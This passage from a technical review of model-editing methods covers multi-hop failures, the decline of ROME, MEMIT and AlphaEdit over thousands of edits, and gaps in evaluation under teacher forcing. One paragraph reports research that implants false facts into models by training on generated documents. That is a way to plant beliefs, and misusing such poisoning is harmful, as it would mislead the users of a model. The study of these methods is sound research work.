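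Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found that fine-tuned models answered 81 to 89% of two-step questions correctly when the edited fact came last, as in the question about the record label. When the edited fact came first, as with the sibling's profession, fine-tuning and a newer method called CaKE were both about 30% accurate. In these cases, the hidden state that should have represented the new intermediate answer was no closer to it than before the edit. The paper's own method moved this state towards the new answer from layer 8 onwards, and its accuracy was higher than the original model's on the same chains with the original facts. The two sets of results come from different benchmarks and models, but they suggest that an edit can change an answer without changing the intermediate step that other questions use.

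Some methods also edit the facts that a change implies. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits related facts along a chain together and improves the average score on two- to four-step questions by 9.4% over the best earlier method. This requires knowing which other facts should change.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares editing located weights with training a model on many generated documents consistent with a false fact, a method that targets no location. Facts implanted through documents often behaved like genuine knowledge in related contexts, whereas facts inserted by editing did not. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile even after training on documents. The comparison does not isolate the effect of location, because the documents describe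 the fact in many contexts, while an editor such as ROME receives a single statement. It does show that editing located weights is not the best way to change what a model knows.

Whether an edit works may also depend on the format of the question. Elhelo and colleagues found components that mattered for a fact in only one format, so they warn that an edit aimed at one format may leave the old fact intact in others.

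### Many successive edits

If each edit changed only one fact, the number and order of edits would not matter. But ROME begins to deteriorate at around 32 successive edits. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that ROME scored about 50% on all three CounterFact measures, as if the model were choosing randomly between the old and new answers. MEMIT, which inserted all 10,000 facts together, scored 98.9% for efficacy, 88.6% for generalisation and 73.7% for specificity. MEMIT does less well when edits are made one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that later edits erased some earlier ones and increasingly affected similar subjects, although MEMIT lost only about a third as many edits as ROME.

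AlphaEdit was designed for this problem. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, its efficacy was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But specificity fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, which shows that a guarantee covering only sampled keys leaves many other facts unprotected.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, reproduced these scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives efficacy.

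| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit may run out of unused directions at around 5,000 edits, but they cannot say whether GPT-J's recovery is real. Another 5,000 edits seem unlikely to repair the damage, so the figures for 5,000 edits may partly reflect a fault in those runs. The decline on general tests is more gradual and easier to believe. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

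AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. After 2,000 edits, its efficacy was 99.8% in Qwen2.5-3B but 45.3% in Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, so the change that AlphaEdit calculates may not reach later layers as intended. A failure of this kind is weak evidence about where Gemma 2 stores facts.

### Answers that the model writes itself

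Most of these scores compare the probabilities of two answers, but users need the model to write the right answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using six editing methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers to questions. The edited models gave the right answer 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier tests.

Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing, a way of testing that gives the model the correct earlier tokens while it predicts each later one. Suppose an edit should make the model say that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. The test supplies "Horacio" before checking for "Coppola", even if the model would have started with another name. Earlier tests also cut the output to the length of the right answer, which hid any contradiction that followed. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing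 via Preference Optimization* (2026) also warns that methods with good scores under teacher forcing often do much worse when the model writes freely.

The average of 38.5% understates how well the methods that edit located weights performed, because it includes one method that succeeded only 1.2% of the time. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. On CounterFact, ROME's success in the same model fell only from 99.6% to 83.6% under the realistic test. But after 1,000 successive edits, average success across the methods tested was about 10%.

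AlphaEdit may have a similar problem. Suresh and Hariharan matched its published probability scores, but the edited models produced incoherent text. They could not determine whether the edits or the published code caused the incoherence.

### Choosing the location during training

Researchers can avoid searching for a fact by choosing where the model learns it. In gradient routing, training examples about a chosen topic can update only a chosen set of weights, while other examples update the rest. Researchers then delete the chosen weights and check whether the model has lost that topic and kept everything else. Such a model could also be used to test causal tracing, because researchers already know which location tracing should find.

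Success with this method shows that a transformer can keep some knowledge in a separate set of weights, but it is not evidence that ordinary models do so. In ordinary training, every example can adjust weights throughout the network, and the loss does not reward keeping a fact in one place.
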